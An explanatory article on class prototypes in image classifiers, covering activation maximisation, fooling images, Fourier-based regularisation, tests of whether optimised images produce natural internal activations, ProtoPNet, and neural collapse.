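# Class prototypes with natural activations: generating and reading inputs that show what a classifier has learned

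## Class scores and images made by optimisation

A class prototype is a synthetic input, usually an image, that shows what a trained classifier has learned about one of its classes. A program starts from a blank or random picture and changes the pixels step by step until the classifier gives the picture a high score for, say, "goldfish". Unlike other pictures made this way, a prototype should also keep the numbers inside the network close to those that real photographs of goldfish produce on average. Tagade and Rumbelow of Leap Laboratories proposed the idea in *Prototype Generation* (2023). They present it as a stricter form of feature visualisation, the older practice of making pictures that show what some part of a network responds to. It uses the same methods as feature visualisation and has the same main problem.

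### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier takes in a picture as a grid of numbers, 150,528 of them at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. The numbers pass through a sequence of layers, each made up of units. Each unit does a small calculation on the outputs of the previous layer, typically a weighted sum followed by a simple non-linear function, and passes on one number, its activation. The activations of a layer together form a vector. The last layer has one unit for each class, such as "goldfish" or "library", and that unit's output is the class's logit, or raw score. A network trained on ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most work on this subject, has 1,000 logits. Training adjusts the weights over more than a million labelled photographs until the correct class usually has the highest logit.

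Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and the sum runs over all classes. Because the probabilities must add up to one, a class's probability can rise when other logits fall, even if its own logit stays the same. In a toy classifier with logits of 2 for lion, 1 for tiger and 0 for library, the lion's probability is about 67%. Raising the lion logit to 6 increases that probability to 99%. Lowering the other two logits by 4 each has the same effect, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

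So it matters which of the two quantities one maximises. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, chose the logit for this reason; they also tried the probability and got less striking pictures. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, had the same experience but were less sure of the explanation, and suggested that softmax may simply be harder to optimise through. The gradient lends some support to both views:

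$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla S_k$$

Part of each step lowers the logits of the other classes. The gradient shrinks to zero as $p_c$ approaches 1, so the optimisation stalls once those logits are low enough, even if the logit of class $c$ is still modest.

### Gradient ascent on the picture

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, treated finding what a unit responds to as an optimisation problem over all possible inputs, which they named activation maximisation. They were unsatisfied with the obvious method of looking up the training images that activate the unit most, because it was unclear how many images to keep, what the images had in common, and which part of each one caused the response.

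The method borrows the main tool of training. Backpropagation, the algorithm that works out how a small change in each weight would change the network's error, can equally well work out how a small change in each pixel would change a logit. Gradient ascent then keeps the weights fixed and moves the pixels:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $x$ is the image and $\eta$ the step size. After a few hundred or a few thousand repetitions the logit is high and the image is whatever made it so.

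The optimisation needs a limit on pixel values, because doubling an image's contrast will often strengthen the response by itself. After every step, Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image so that its norm (the square root of the sum of squared pixel values) matched the average norm of the examples in the dataset. Their networks were small and were trained without labels on handwritten digits or 12-by-12 patches of natural images, so they optimised images for hidden units instead of classes. From nine random starting points, most runs produced roughly the same pattern, which they had not expected because a third-layer unit computes such an irregular function.

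Simonyan and colleagues took the technique to an ImageNet classifier trained with labels, where each class has its own output unit and therefore an obvious target. They also replaced the fixed norm by a penalty:

$$\arg\max_x \; S_c(x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert_2^2$$

The method searches for the image that maximises the class logit minus a constant $\lambda$ times the squared norm of the image. The network takes images with the average training image subtracted, so the all-zero starting image represents that average, which is added back at the end.

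Writing out one step of ascent on this objective shows what the penalty does:

$$x \leftarrow (1 - 2\eta\lambda)\,x + \eta \, \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Each step fades the whole image slightly towards the average, then adds a small change that raises the logit. Colour remains only where these changes keep restoring it. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, describe the resulting images as usually mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour in strategic places, and often unnatural despite the strong response.

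This kind of penalty is limited because it depends only on the total departure from grey. Randomly shuffling a photograph's pixels leaves its squared size unchanged. Measuring the distance from a better centre than grey also has limited benefit. On a small network for handwritten digits, Montavon and colleagues penalised the distance from the mean image of the class. The network classified the resulting images with full certainty, but they were neither sharp nor realistic.

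### Why the ascent ends in noise

A classifier can give a high score to an image that people can't recognise. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed this with AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network. Gradient ascent, starting from the average image plus a little noise, produced mostly unrecognisable images that AlexNet classified with 99.99% confidence.

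Evolutionary algorithms, which use no gradients, gave similar results. One that mutated individual pixels and kept the highest-scoring images found pictures with at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes. Another, whose encoding favoured symmetry and repetition, reached a median confidence of 88.11% over all classes, about the same as for real photographs. The problem is therefore not limited to gradient ascent. All of these figures are softmax probabilities, which can also rise because rival logits fall, so they do not by themselves establish that the target logits were unusually high.

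Nguyen and colleagues offered a leading hypothesis to explain this. Such a classifier is a discriminative model, which learns the probability of a label given an image, and so draws boundaries between classes, but doesn't learn how probable the image itself is. In a space with 150,000 dimensions, the region on the lion side of all the boundaries can be far larger than the part of it that photographs of lions occupy. Training constrains the network where there are photographs. Elsewhere the logit takes whatever value the weights produce, so an optimiser that can move anywhere in the space is unlikely to end up among the photographs.

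Fifteen rounds of retraining with the fooling images as an extra class made no difference to the digit classifier, and evolution found new fooling images each time. With ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence for newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%, though the retrained network seems largely to have learned to recognise their style. It also put 45 of 70 recognisable images made with the same encoding into the new class.

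None of this yet accounts for why the results of gradient ascent look like static in particular. Part of the answer is arithmetic. Change every pixel value by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the logit, and to a first approximation the logit goes up by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

a sum with 150,528 terms. Changes too small to see add up to a large gain, and nobody has to draw a mane. The same effect lies behind adversarial examples, photographs altered so slightly that a person notices nothing while the classifier's answer changes completely.

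The rest has to do with how the networks are built. Many layers shrink their input by skipping positions or merging neighbouring ones, and Olah and colleagues note that backpropagation through such layers leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. An image optimised by following the gradient picks up this pattern. They say they do not fully understand the noise, and tuning the step size did not remove it. If the ascent runs long enough, something of what the unit detects tends to appear, but it is obscured by the high-frequency patterns.

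### Fourier coordinates and random transformations

Regularisation is anything that steers the optimisation away from noise, and by 2017 most papers on feature visualisation had their own version. One method is to blur the image at every step, but this also blurs its edges. Another is to add a separately trained model of what photographs look like, which gives the most lifelike pictures but makes it hard to tell what came from the classifier and what from the other model. Olah and colleagues got good results with two much simpler methods.

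The first is to change the image randomly before each step. Their recipe pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, scales it by up to 5% either way, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding off. Noise patterns that raise the logit only when every pixel is in exactly the right place lose their advantage, because these changes disrupt them but leave a feature such as a dog's ear recognisable.

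The second device changes the coordinates. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light to fine grain, and the optimiser adjusts the strengths of the waves in place of the pixels. In photographs the broad waves carry most of the energy, so Olah and colleagues rescaled the coordinates to give all frequencies equal energy, and treated the correlations between colour channels in a similar way. As a result, large shapes form quickly and fine grain slowly. If $z$ stands for the wave strengths, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ for the conversion back to pixels and $\tau$ for that step's random transformation, the update is

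$$z \leftarrow z + \eta \, \nabla_z \, S_c\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z))\big)$$

They ran it for 2,560 steps with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts its step sizes, at a learning rate of 0.05.

Changing coordinates does not change the objective, so optimisation can still find any noisy image with a very high logit. The new coordinates only make it slower or less likely to do so. Olah and colleagues could not determine whether their parameterisation regularises the optimisation or only speeds it up; their runs were still improving when they stopped.

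Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) still used this recipe in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, applying a 1,000-step version to the logits of three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that lets every patch of the image exchange information with every other. All four produced red-and-black spots for "ladybug". The transformer's pictures were more diffuse, while the smallest convolutional network, MobileNet, tended to fill the frame with copies of the same insect. These are judgements by eye, as most are in this literature.

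Much of the practical work uses shared code. Olah's group released its methods as Lucid, a library for TensorFlow. Developers with no connection to the original team adapted it for PyTorch as Lucent, which PyPI's *torch-lucent* page still labels "pre-alpha". Ecosyste.ms' *Lucid library adapted for PyTorch* page dates Lucent to May 2020 and its last recorded change to March 2025.

### Other things called prototypes

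Montavon and colleagues had already used "prototype" for an input produced by activation maximisation, with no condition on what happens inside the network. Tagade and Rumbelow use the word more narrowly. It also has two other meanings in machine learning, and both cause confusion.

In ordinary speech a prototype is a typical example, and some researchers use the word for a real item picked from a dataset to represent a class. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (Blandfort, Hees and Patton, 2018) instead uses it for characteristic inputs for a model, and lists methods that select examples under a different heading. The reason to make an image rather than pick one is that a picked image contains much besides what the network responded to. Olah and colleagues argue that an optimised image separates what causes the response from what merely accompanies the cause.

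The argument is sound within its limits, but the evidence suggests that real examples are more useful. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports that real examples explained the activations of units far better than feature visualisations did for every network compared. This included a network trained to resist adversarial examples, whose visualisations were clearly better than those of its ordinary counterpart. In practice, the two kinds of picture work best together. For example, a single optimised image suggested that one unit examined by Olah and colleagues detected the tops of dogs' heads. More varied optimised images suggested fur texture, and a search of the dataset supported this by finding, among the dogs, a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

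The other meaning belongs to a family of classifiers with prototypes built in. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best known, ProtoPNet, and tested it on 200 species of birds. Its convolutional layers reduce a photograph to a 7-by-7 grid of vectors. Each class owns ten prototypes, which are vectors of the same length, and the network compares every prototype with all 49 positions. If $d$ is the distance to the closest one, the similarity score is

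$$\log \frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

with $\epsilon$ a small constant. The logits are weighted sums of these scores. For a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the prototype for that bird's head scored 3.954 and the one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow 1.447. During training, a projection step replaces each prototype by the nearest vector that a patch of a training image of the same class produces, so that every prototype has a real patch to illustrate it.

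Chen and colleagues rightly object that activation maximisation does not explain how a network reaches its decisions, whereas the prototypes in their own network, ProtoPNet, are part of the decision. An image with a high goldfish logit shows what the classifier would accept as a goldfish, but not how it classified any particular photograph. However, getting ProtoPNet's explanations from an ordinary trained classifier requires changing its architecture and retraining it, while gradient ascent works on any network that has gradients.

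ProtoPNet's projection step ensures that each prototype is a vector that a real photograph produced inside the network. Activation maximisation uses gradient ascent to make an image with a high logit, but the activations that lead to that logit may be unlike those of any photograph. Tagade and Rumbelow set out to answer the criticism that images made by feature visualisation usually produce such unnatural activations.

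## Why a prototype's internal activations should resemble those of real images

The criticism comes from *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023). They compared a classifier's internal activations for optimised images with those for photographs of the same class. They found little in common in most layers, and concluded that feature visualisation does not explain how neural networks process natural images. That conclusion rests partly on the measurements and partly on an argument about what a visualisation is for.

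### The shared-path argument

Researchers make feature visualisations to learn what a network does in ordinary use. Erhan and colleagues hoped in 2009 that the pattern a unit responds to most would be a good first approximation to what the unit does, and *Feature Visualization* promises examples of what a network is "looking for". A classifier is ordinarily used on photographs, so a goldfish visualisation should help a reader understand how the network processes photographs of goldfish.

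Photographs of the same class share features. Cats have paws and airplanes have wings, though either can appear against a blue sky. If some units respond to paws, most cat photographs will excite them to some degree, and two cat photographs will on average excite more of the same units than a cat photograph and an airplane photograph will. A good cat visualisation contains typical cat features, so it should excite those units too. If it reaches a high cat logit through other units, it does not explain how the network processes cat photographs.

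Suppose, as a toy example, that the cat logit is the sum of three activations, from units that respond to paws, whiskers and fine stripes. A typical photograph of a tabby gives 4, 4 and 1, for a logit of 9. Gradient ascent may strengthen only the stripes and produce an image that gives 0, 0 and 15, for a higher logit of 15. A viewer would think from this image that the network recognises cats by their stripes, although paws and whiskers contributed 8 of the photograph's 9 points.

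Geirhos and colleagues use "path" to mean the part of the network that leads from first-layer units to the unit under study. Because units activate to different degrees rather than being simply on or off a path, they compare two paths by correlating activations layer by layer instead of counting shared units. The idea came from networks they had altered to send photographs and visualisations through separate units.

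Work on adversarial examples independently supports the premise that classes have characteristic paths. *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (2019) identifies the connections that matter most to a network's decisions for each class, then measures what share of an image's important connections belong to the path of its predicted class. For normal photographs that had not been used to define the class paths, the share was almost always 1. For adversarial images it was mostly lower. *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network* (2024) compared adversarial versions of small photographs with genuine images of the category the classifier wrongly assigned them, and found significantly different pathways. Both studies used altered photographs, which are much closer to real images than anything generated from noise, yet the network still classified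 them through different connections than it used for genuine images of the same class.

### The check on Inception-V1

Geirhos and colleagues tested this argument on Inception-V1, an older ImageNet classifier that Olah and colleagues had studied under the name GoogLeNet. They visualised units in the last layer because each of those units stands for a known class. For each of ten randomly chosen classes, they made ten images with Lucent's version of Olah's method. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

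For two inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$, the similarity at layer $l$ is

$$s_l(x_i, x_j) = \rho\big(f_l(x_i),\, f_l(x_j)\big)$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the vector of activations at that layer and $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, the correlation between the activations' ranks in the two vectors. It is 1 if the activations have the same order of strength for both inputs, around 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

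A raw correlation is hard to judge by itself. Photographs of one class differ in background, pose and lighting, so even they are far from perfectly correlated: in a similar check, Tagade and Rumbelow found an average of only 0.50 between single photographs and their class's mean activations. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used photographs to set the two ends of a scale:

$$n_l = \frac{\bar{s}_l^{\,\text{vis}} - \bar{s}_l^{\,\text{diff}}}{\bar{s}_l^{\,\text{same}} - \bar{s}_l^{\,\text{diff}}}$$

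The three averages are for a photograph and a visualisation of the same class ("vis"), two photographs of different classes ("diff") and two photographs of the same class ("same"). A score of 1 means the visualisations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other. A score of 0 means the visualisations resemble photographs of their class no more than photographs of other classes do. With made-up averages of 0.50 for "same", 0.30 for "diff" and 0.35 for "vis", the score is 0.25. In this example, a score of 0 would correspond to a correlation of 0.30, not zero.

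An image without the background or pose of any particular photograph can exceed 1, which Geirhos and colleagues treat as the highest value one can expect. Tagade and Rumbelow later reported values above 1 for their prototypes in some layers.

Geirhos and colleagues could not compare every pair of images. Inception-V1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, the largest with 802,816 activations, and one Spearman correlation at that size takes about a third of a second. They estimated that comparing ImageNet's validation photographs across all pairs of different classes would take 1,800 years. They therefore used only ten classes and compared only every tenth same-class pair, every hundredth different-class pair and every fifth pair of a photograph and a visualisation.

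The score stayed close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers. In many of these layers, photographs of cats resembled cat visualisations about as much as they resembled photographs of flowers, airplanes or pizza. In the last third, the similarity rose. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, which use the activations' values instead of their ranks, gave the same result. Cosine similarity was also fast enough to compute for every pair among the ten classes, so the skipped pairs can't account for the result.

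Olah and colleagues had already suspected that static activates units in ways that don't occur in real life. The images in this check came from their own method for reducing static, which uses Fourier coordinates and random transformations. The method made the images look better to people, but most of the network still processed them differently from photographs.

### Reading the scores layer by layer

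The earliest layers matter least. They respond to edges and colours, which depend little on the class, so the two photograph averages can be close, and the formula then divides by the small gap between them. With averages of 0.32 and 0.30, for example, a visualisation at 0.28 scores −1 although all three values are nearly equal. Geirhos and colleagues dropped the few layers where the gap was below 0.01 and smoothed the curve over seven layers. They also accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in its low-level features. Their argument relies on the middle and higher layers, which Olah and colleagues describe as responding to parts of objects and to more complex concepts. A visualisation that explains how the network recognises cats should match cat photographs in those layers.

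The rise in similarity over the last third of the network is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. The logit is a weighted sum of the activations just before it, so any image with a high cat logit, whether a prototype or a photograph, needs strong activations where the weights for "cat" are large. The objective therefore produces some similarity near the output, whatever happens in earlier layers. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that a high correlation in late layers does not show that the activations arose along the same path. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar "diverging-merging" pattern, in which an adversarial image's path leaves that of the original photograph and joins that of real images of the wrong class.

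One weakness of the measure is that it depends on where features appear in an image as well as on which features are present. The 802,816 activations of the largest layer come from 64 detectors, each applied at 112 by 112 positions, and the correlation treats every position separately. Two images with the same features in different places can therefore correlate poorly. The scale partly corrects for this, because the same effect lowers the similarity between photographs. But photographs often have one main object near the middle, while visualisations tend to scatter repeated fragments over the whole frame, so part of the measured difference may come from layout. Averaging each detector's activations over all positions before the comparison would show how large that part is.

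An anonymous reviewer raised another possibility, that the visualisations fail because they are unlike the training data, as many harmless photographs are. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the photograph averages with two other datasets. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes but is different enough that standard models are roughly 10–15% less accurate on it, and NINCO contains no ImageNet classes. In both, photographs of the same class still resembled each other far more than ImageNet photographs resembled visualisations, except in the last few layers.

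This result rules out the idea that any unfamiliar input scatters the activations. It does not fully answer the reviewer's question, because both images in each new pair came from the unfamiliar dataset, NINCO, whereas each visualisation was compared with familiar photographs. Geirhos and colleagues leave open the possibility that visualisations are much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

### How much a mismatch proves

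Different activations don't always mean a different explanation. Suppose a unit adds two activations from the layer before. One image gives 3 and 1, another gives 1 and 3, and the unit outputs 4 both times. The rank correlation between the two pairs is −1, yet any later layer that depends only on this unit computes the same values for both images. The mismatch is harmless for predicting the logit, but it matters for learning which features photographs of the class usually contain.

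The same problem arises when researchers overwrite a network's activations and watch how the output changes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common versions of this experiment produce activations unlike any natural ones. Sometimes this doesn't affect the claim being tested, but sometimes it activates "hidden pathways", which produce the expected output by a mechanism the network does not normally use. The paper concludes that any divergence is potentially harmful unless the next layer's weights cancel it out, and it offers no general method for identifying the harmful ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses this open problem and explains that it is hard partly because nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

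A low score is a reason to distrust a visualisation, but it can't by itself show that the visualisation is misleading. Close agreement in the activations is more informative. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a paper on methods that identify the parts of an image behind a decision, explains that this is because each layer is a fixed calculation, so it tends to produce nearly the same output when it receives nearly the same activations. If two inputs produce identical activations throughout a layer, and no connection bypasses that layer, everything after it is identical too.

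Spearman similarity doesn't establish that kind of closeness, because it ignores magnitudes. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity also stay the same if every activation in a layer doubles. Geirhos and colleagues observe that visualisations usually produce much larger activations than photographs do. An image could therefore get a perfect score on all three measures even if its activations were far larger than those of any photograph.

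They call their check necessary but not sufficient. Suppose all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic visualisation of cows on grass would pass the check, but viewers would wrongly believe that the unit detects cows. Real photographs also pass by definition, including the ones that activate a unit most, so passing doesn't distinguish an informative picture from an ordinary one. The check is useful only alongside a second requirement, such as a high logit.

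Ten classes, one network and one method are also too little evidence to support the statement that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) has since made a similar comparison on newer designs, including vision transformers. It uses a "plausibility score" to measure how far a visualisation departs from photographs of its class in the intermediate layers. It too warns that no single measure of this kind is enough.

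### The cost of demanding naturalness

Geirhos and colleagues assume that the purpose is to explain how a network handles natural images, but someone looking for hidden faults may need to find unnatural activations. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) makes this case with trojans, faults planted in a model so that a trigger feature causes a chosen wrong answer. Methods that search a dataset can't reveal a trojan unless the dataset contains the trigger, whereas a method that makes its own images can in principle produce it. The paper tested seven such methods on planted trojans and found that they were more effective, with less to work from, than tools that highlight the important parts of a given image, though they still needed much improvement.

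An attacker could train a classifier to call anything with a small green star on it a goldfish. The star may raise the goldfish logit through units that photographs of goldfish barely activate. A search that accepts only images with typical goldfish activations would then reject images with the star and miss the trojan. It would also miss accidental faults that work the same way. A strict enough naturalness requirement therefore removes much of the advantage that optimisation has over looking through photographs.

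Olah and colleagues describe this trade-off as a spectrum. Unregularised optimisation, at one end, avoids misleading correlations but has little connection with real use. Real photographs, at the other end, are closely connected with real use but can contain misleading correlations. Where to work on the spectrum depends on the question. Requiring natural activations is sensible for learning what the network usually relies on in photographs of goldfish, but an auditor who wants to know what else could produce the answer "goldfish" should also search without that requirement.

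Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and combining it with real examples and other methods. They also want anyone who proposes a new visualisation method to run their check on it. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses the statistics of real images' features to guide the optimisation itself.

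## Defining a prototype: a high class score near the class's mean activations

The check by Geirhos and colleagues is run on existing visualisations and compares individual images with each other. Tagade and Rumbelow made the comparison part of their definition of a prototype, and used the mean activations of a class's photographs instead of individual photographs. They define a prototype as an input that maximally activates a class's logit while keeping the model's internal activations close to the distribution of natural inputs. It should combine the representative features of most images in the class. Two formal conditions specify what "close" means.

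### The two conditions

Let $\mathbb{I}$ be the set of all natural images that the model would assign to the class. Write $A_l(x)$ for the activation vector that an input $x$ causes at layer $l$, and $\bar{A}_l$ for the average of these vectors over $\mathbb{I}$. The first condition uses L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two vectors. For a prototype $P$ and every natural image $I$ in $\mathbb{I}$,

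$$\sum_l \lVert \bar{A}_l - A_l(P) \rVert_1 \;\le\; \sum_l \lVert \bar{A}_l - A_l(I) \rVert_1$$

The second condition uses Spearman similarity $\rho$, and has to hold at every layer $l$ as well as for every $I$:

$$\rho\big(\bar{A}_l, A_l(P)\big) \;\ge\; \rho\big(\bar{A}_l, A_l(I)\big)$$

So the prototype must be at least as close to the class average as any real image of the class.

Taken literally, this definition requires the prototype's activations to be at least as close to the class mean as those of any goldfish photograph anyone could take, and nobody can collect every such photograph. In their experiments, Tagade and Rumbelow instead use 100 photographs per class and compare the prototype's distance from the mean with the photographs' average distance. Even by this easier standard, their prototypes pass in most layers but not all.

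The first condition is easier to satisfy than it looks because it sums over all layers, and the largest layers dominate the total. An average error of 0.01 per activation in Inception-V1's largest layer, which has 802,816 activations, adds about 8,000 to the total, while an error of 5 in each of the 1,000 logits adds only 5,000. A prototype could therefore make up for a poor match near the output with a slightly better one near the input. Tagade and Rumbelow prevent this by reporting the distances for each layer separately.

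An image usually can't match the class's mean activations exactly at every layer, because each activation is averaged separately. For example, many units output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If two images give such a unit inputs of −2 and 2, its average input is 0 and its average output is 1. No single image can reproduce both averages, because an input of 0 produces an output of 0.

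Neither formula includes the logit, so an image could satisfy both conditions with a logit no higher than an ordinary photograph's. The phrase "maximally activates" sets no threshold either. The definition makes most sense if a prototype is the input with the highest logit among those that meet both conditions.

### Rank order and magnitude

Tagade and Rumbelow kept Spearman similarity to compare their results directly with those of Geirhos and colleagues. They added L1 distance because Spearman similarity does not measure activation magnitudes. They argue that these magnitudes carry relevant information because the classifier's input images all go through the same preprocessing.

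A layer with four units is enough to show the two measures disagreeing:

| Input | Activations | Spearman similarity to the mean | L1 distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class mean | 4, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prototype | 8, 4, 2, 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Natural image | 3, 1, 2, 0 | 0.8 | 3 |

The prototype's activations have the same order as the mean's, so its similarity is perfect. The natural image swaps the second and third units. Each of those ranks is off by one, which gives

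$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,(0^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 0^2)}{4\,(4^2 - 1)} = 0.8$$

On L1 distance the prototype loses by 7 to 3, because it doubles every activation.

The doubling can affect later layers. Suppose a unit in the next layer subtracts 5 from the first activation and outputs the result if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 for the mean and for the natural image, but 3 for the prototype. The prototype therefore switches on a unit that the natural image leaves off, despite the perfect rank correlation at the layer before.

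L1 distance alone would not be enough either. If we swapped the last two rows of the table, the generated image would have activations 3, 1, 2, 0 and the photograph 8, 4, 2, 0. The generated image would then be closer to the class mean in L1 distance, but its activations would match the mean's rank order less well than the photograph's.

The two measures also weight units differently. Spearman similarity depends as much on the order of a hundred barely active units as on the order of a hundred strongly active ones, while L1 distance depends mostly on units with large differences. Neither measure reflects how much a unit affects the logit.

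### Constraint, penalty or check

Closeness to natural activations can be a hard constraint on the optimisation, a term in the objective that is balanced against the logit, or a test of the finished image.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used an early limit on activations in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. They used a separately trained generator network to turn a vector of activations, called a code, into a picture, and ran gradient ascent on the code instead of the pixels. They clipped each number in the code to between 0 and three times its standard deviation over real images. This crude limit substantially improved the pictures, but it treats each unit separately, so two units that never respond together in photographs could both be at their maximum. It also restricts only the code, and the finished picture may cause different activations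 in the classifier.

With a penalty, the optimiser can move any distance from the mean, provided that the logit increases by more than the penalty does. Montavon and colleagues took this approach in pixel space, penalising distance from the mean image of a digit class. If the penalty's weight is too low, the image drifts away from anything natural, and if it is too high, the image reproduces the mean.

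Tagade and Rumbelow mainly use closeness as a check. Their loss combines the negative of the logit with a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, and does not include the class mean. But they used Spearman similarity to choose the settings of the random transformations, so closeness influences the pictures indirectly. They did not use L1 distance for that choice, which makes it the more independent of their two tests.

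A check can reject a bad image but not improve it. However, it gives the optimiser no opportunity to exploit weaknesses in the measure. It also keeps real photographs out of the ascent, which matters to Tagade and Rumbelow because they present prototypes as a data-independent way of studying a model. Computing the class mean requires photographs, but only for tuning the transformations and for the final measurement.

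### The mean, exaggerated

A high logit and closeness to the mean are different goals, and a small model shows what happens when a penalty combines them. It is an illustration, not Tagade and Rumbelow's own derivation. Take one layer with activation vector $a$, and suppose the logit is a weighted sum $w \cdot a$ of its activations, as it is for the last layer before the output (apart from a constant). Suppose also that the activations of natural images of the class follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each unit varies within the class and which units vary together. The optimiser then maximises

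$$w \cdot a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)$$

The second term is $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the Gaussian density, up to a constant. It charges more for a departure that is rare within the class than for one that is common. At the maximum the gradient is zero, so $w = \lambda \Sigma^{-1}(a - \mu)$, and therefore

$$a^* = \mu + \frac{\Sigma w}{\lambda}, \qquad w \cdot a^* = w \cdot \mu + \frac{w^\top \Sigma w}{\lambda}$$

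The last term can't be negative, so the optimum is the class mean pushed in a direction that raises the score.

Suppose $\mu = (3, 1)$, $w = (1, 0.5)$ and $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, so both units have variance 1 and vary independently. The logit at the mean is 3.5. With $\lambda = 2$, the optimum is $(3.5, 1.25)$, with a logit of 4.125. A weaker penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$ moves the optimum to $(5, 2)$, with a logit of 6.

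The L1 distances from the mean are 0.75 and 3. A natural image in this model lies about 1.6 from the mean on average, so the milder exaggeration is closer than the average natural image and the stronger one is farther away. If the distance were instead capped at 1.6, the optimiser would raise the unit with the larger weight by the full 1.6 and leave the second unit at its mean, giving $(4.6, 1)$ and a logit of 5.1.

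Variation within the class affects the result as much as the weights do. Suppose the first unit has variance 0.25 and the second has variance 4. With $\lambda = 2$ the logit is again 4.125, but the optimum is now $(3.125, 2)$. The second unit has doubled from its mean, although it has half the weight of the first, because it varies more within the class. The resulting picture would have the same score but a different emphasis.

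Correlation between units is more awkward, because it can raise units that add nothing to the logit. Suppose the "cow" logit gives weight 1 to a unit for horns and weight 0 to a unit for grass, both units have variance 1, and their correlation across photographs of cows is 0.8. Then $\Sigma w = (1, 0.8)$, so the optimum has more grass as well as more horns. Olah and colleagues valued optimised images for separating causes from the things that usually accompany them, and a penalty based on natural variation within the class partly undoes that separation.

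The exaggeration arises because the penalty is centred on the class. Montavon and colleagues describe an objective that instead adds the logarithm of the class probability, $\log p(c \mid x)$, to $\log p(x)$, the log-density of natural inputs from all classes. By Bayes' rule, the sum equals $\log p(x \mid c)$ plus a constant, provided that both models are accurate, so the maximum is the most likely input for the class. For a Gaussian class, this input is the mean, without exaggeration. A density for the class alone already includes the evidence about the class, so adding the class score counts that evidence twice.

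Whether the exaggeration is a fault depends on what the viewer wants to know. An exaggerated prototype shows what raises the class score, which an accurate average may not. But $\lambda$ controls the amount of exaggeration, and nothing in the classifier determines the right value.

### Neural collapse near the output

In some networks, pursuing either goal also helps achieve the other near the output. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three designs on seven image datasets, and kept training them long after they had almost stopped misclassifying their training images. They observed a pattern, which they named neural collapse, in the last layer before the logits.

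As this late phase of training proceeds, the activations for each class's training images converge on their class mean. The class means end up equally far from the global mean $\mu_G$, the average over all classes, and the angle between any two, measured from $\mu_G$, is the same and as large as possible. For $C$ classes, the cosine of this angle is $-1/(C-1)$, so the angle is 120 degrees for three classes and almost exactly a right angle for 1,000.

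The weights, meanwhile, line up with the means:

$$w_c = \alpha\,(\mu_c - \mu_G)$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The classifier's decision comes down to choosing the class with the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues proved that these last two properties follow from the other two if the final layer is optimal for the activations it receives.

The logit therefore rises fastest in the direction from the global mean to the class mean. Suppose there are three classes, each class mean lies at a distance of 2 from the global mean, $\alpha$ is 1, and every logit is 0 at the global mean. Moving straight from the global mean to one class mean raises that class's logit from 0 to 4, so up to this point a higher logit also means being closer to the class mean. Moving the same distance again in that direction raises the logit to 8 but moves the input's activations away from the class mean. That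 class mean is still the nearest one, so the classifier's answer does not reveal the overshoot.

Complete collapse would also limit the distance condition to inputs exactly on the mean, because all photographs of the class would lie there. The exaggerated mean would reduce to the mean too, since the second term in its formula vanishes as $\Sigma$ shrinks to zero.

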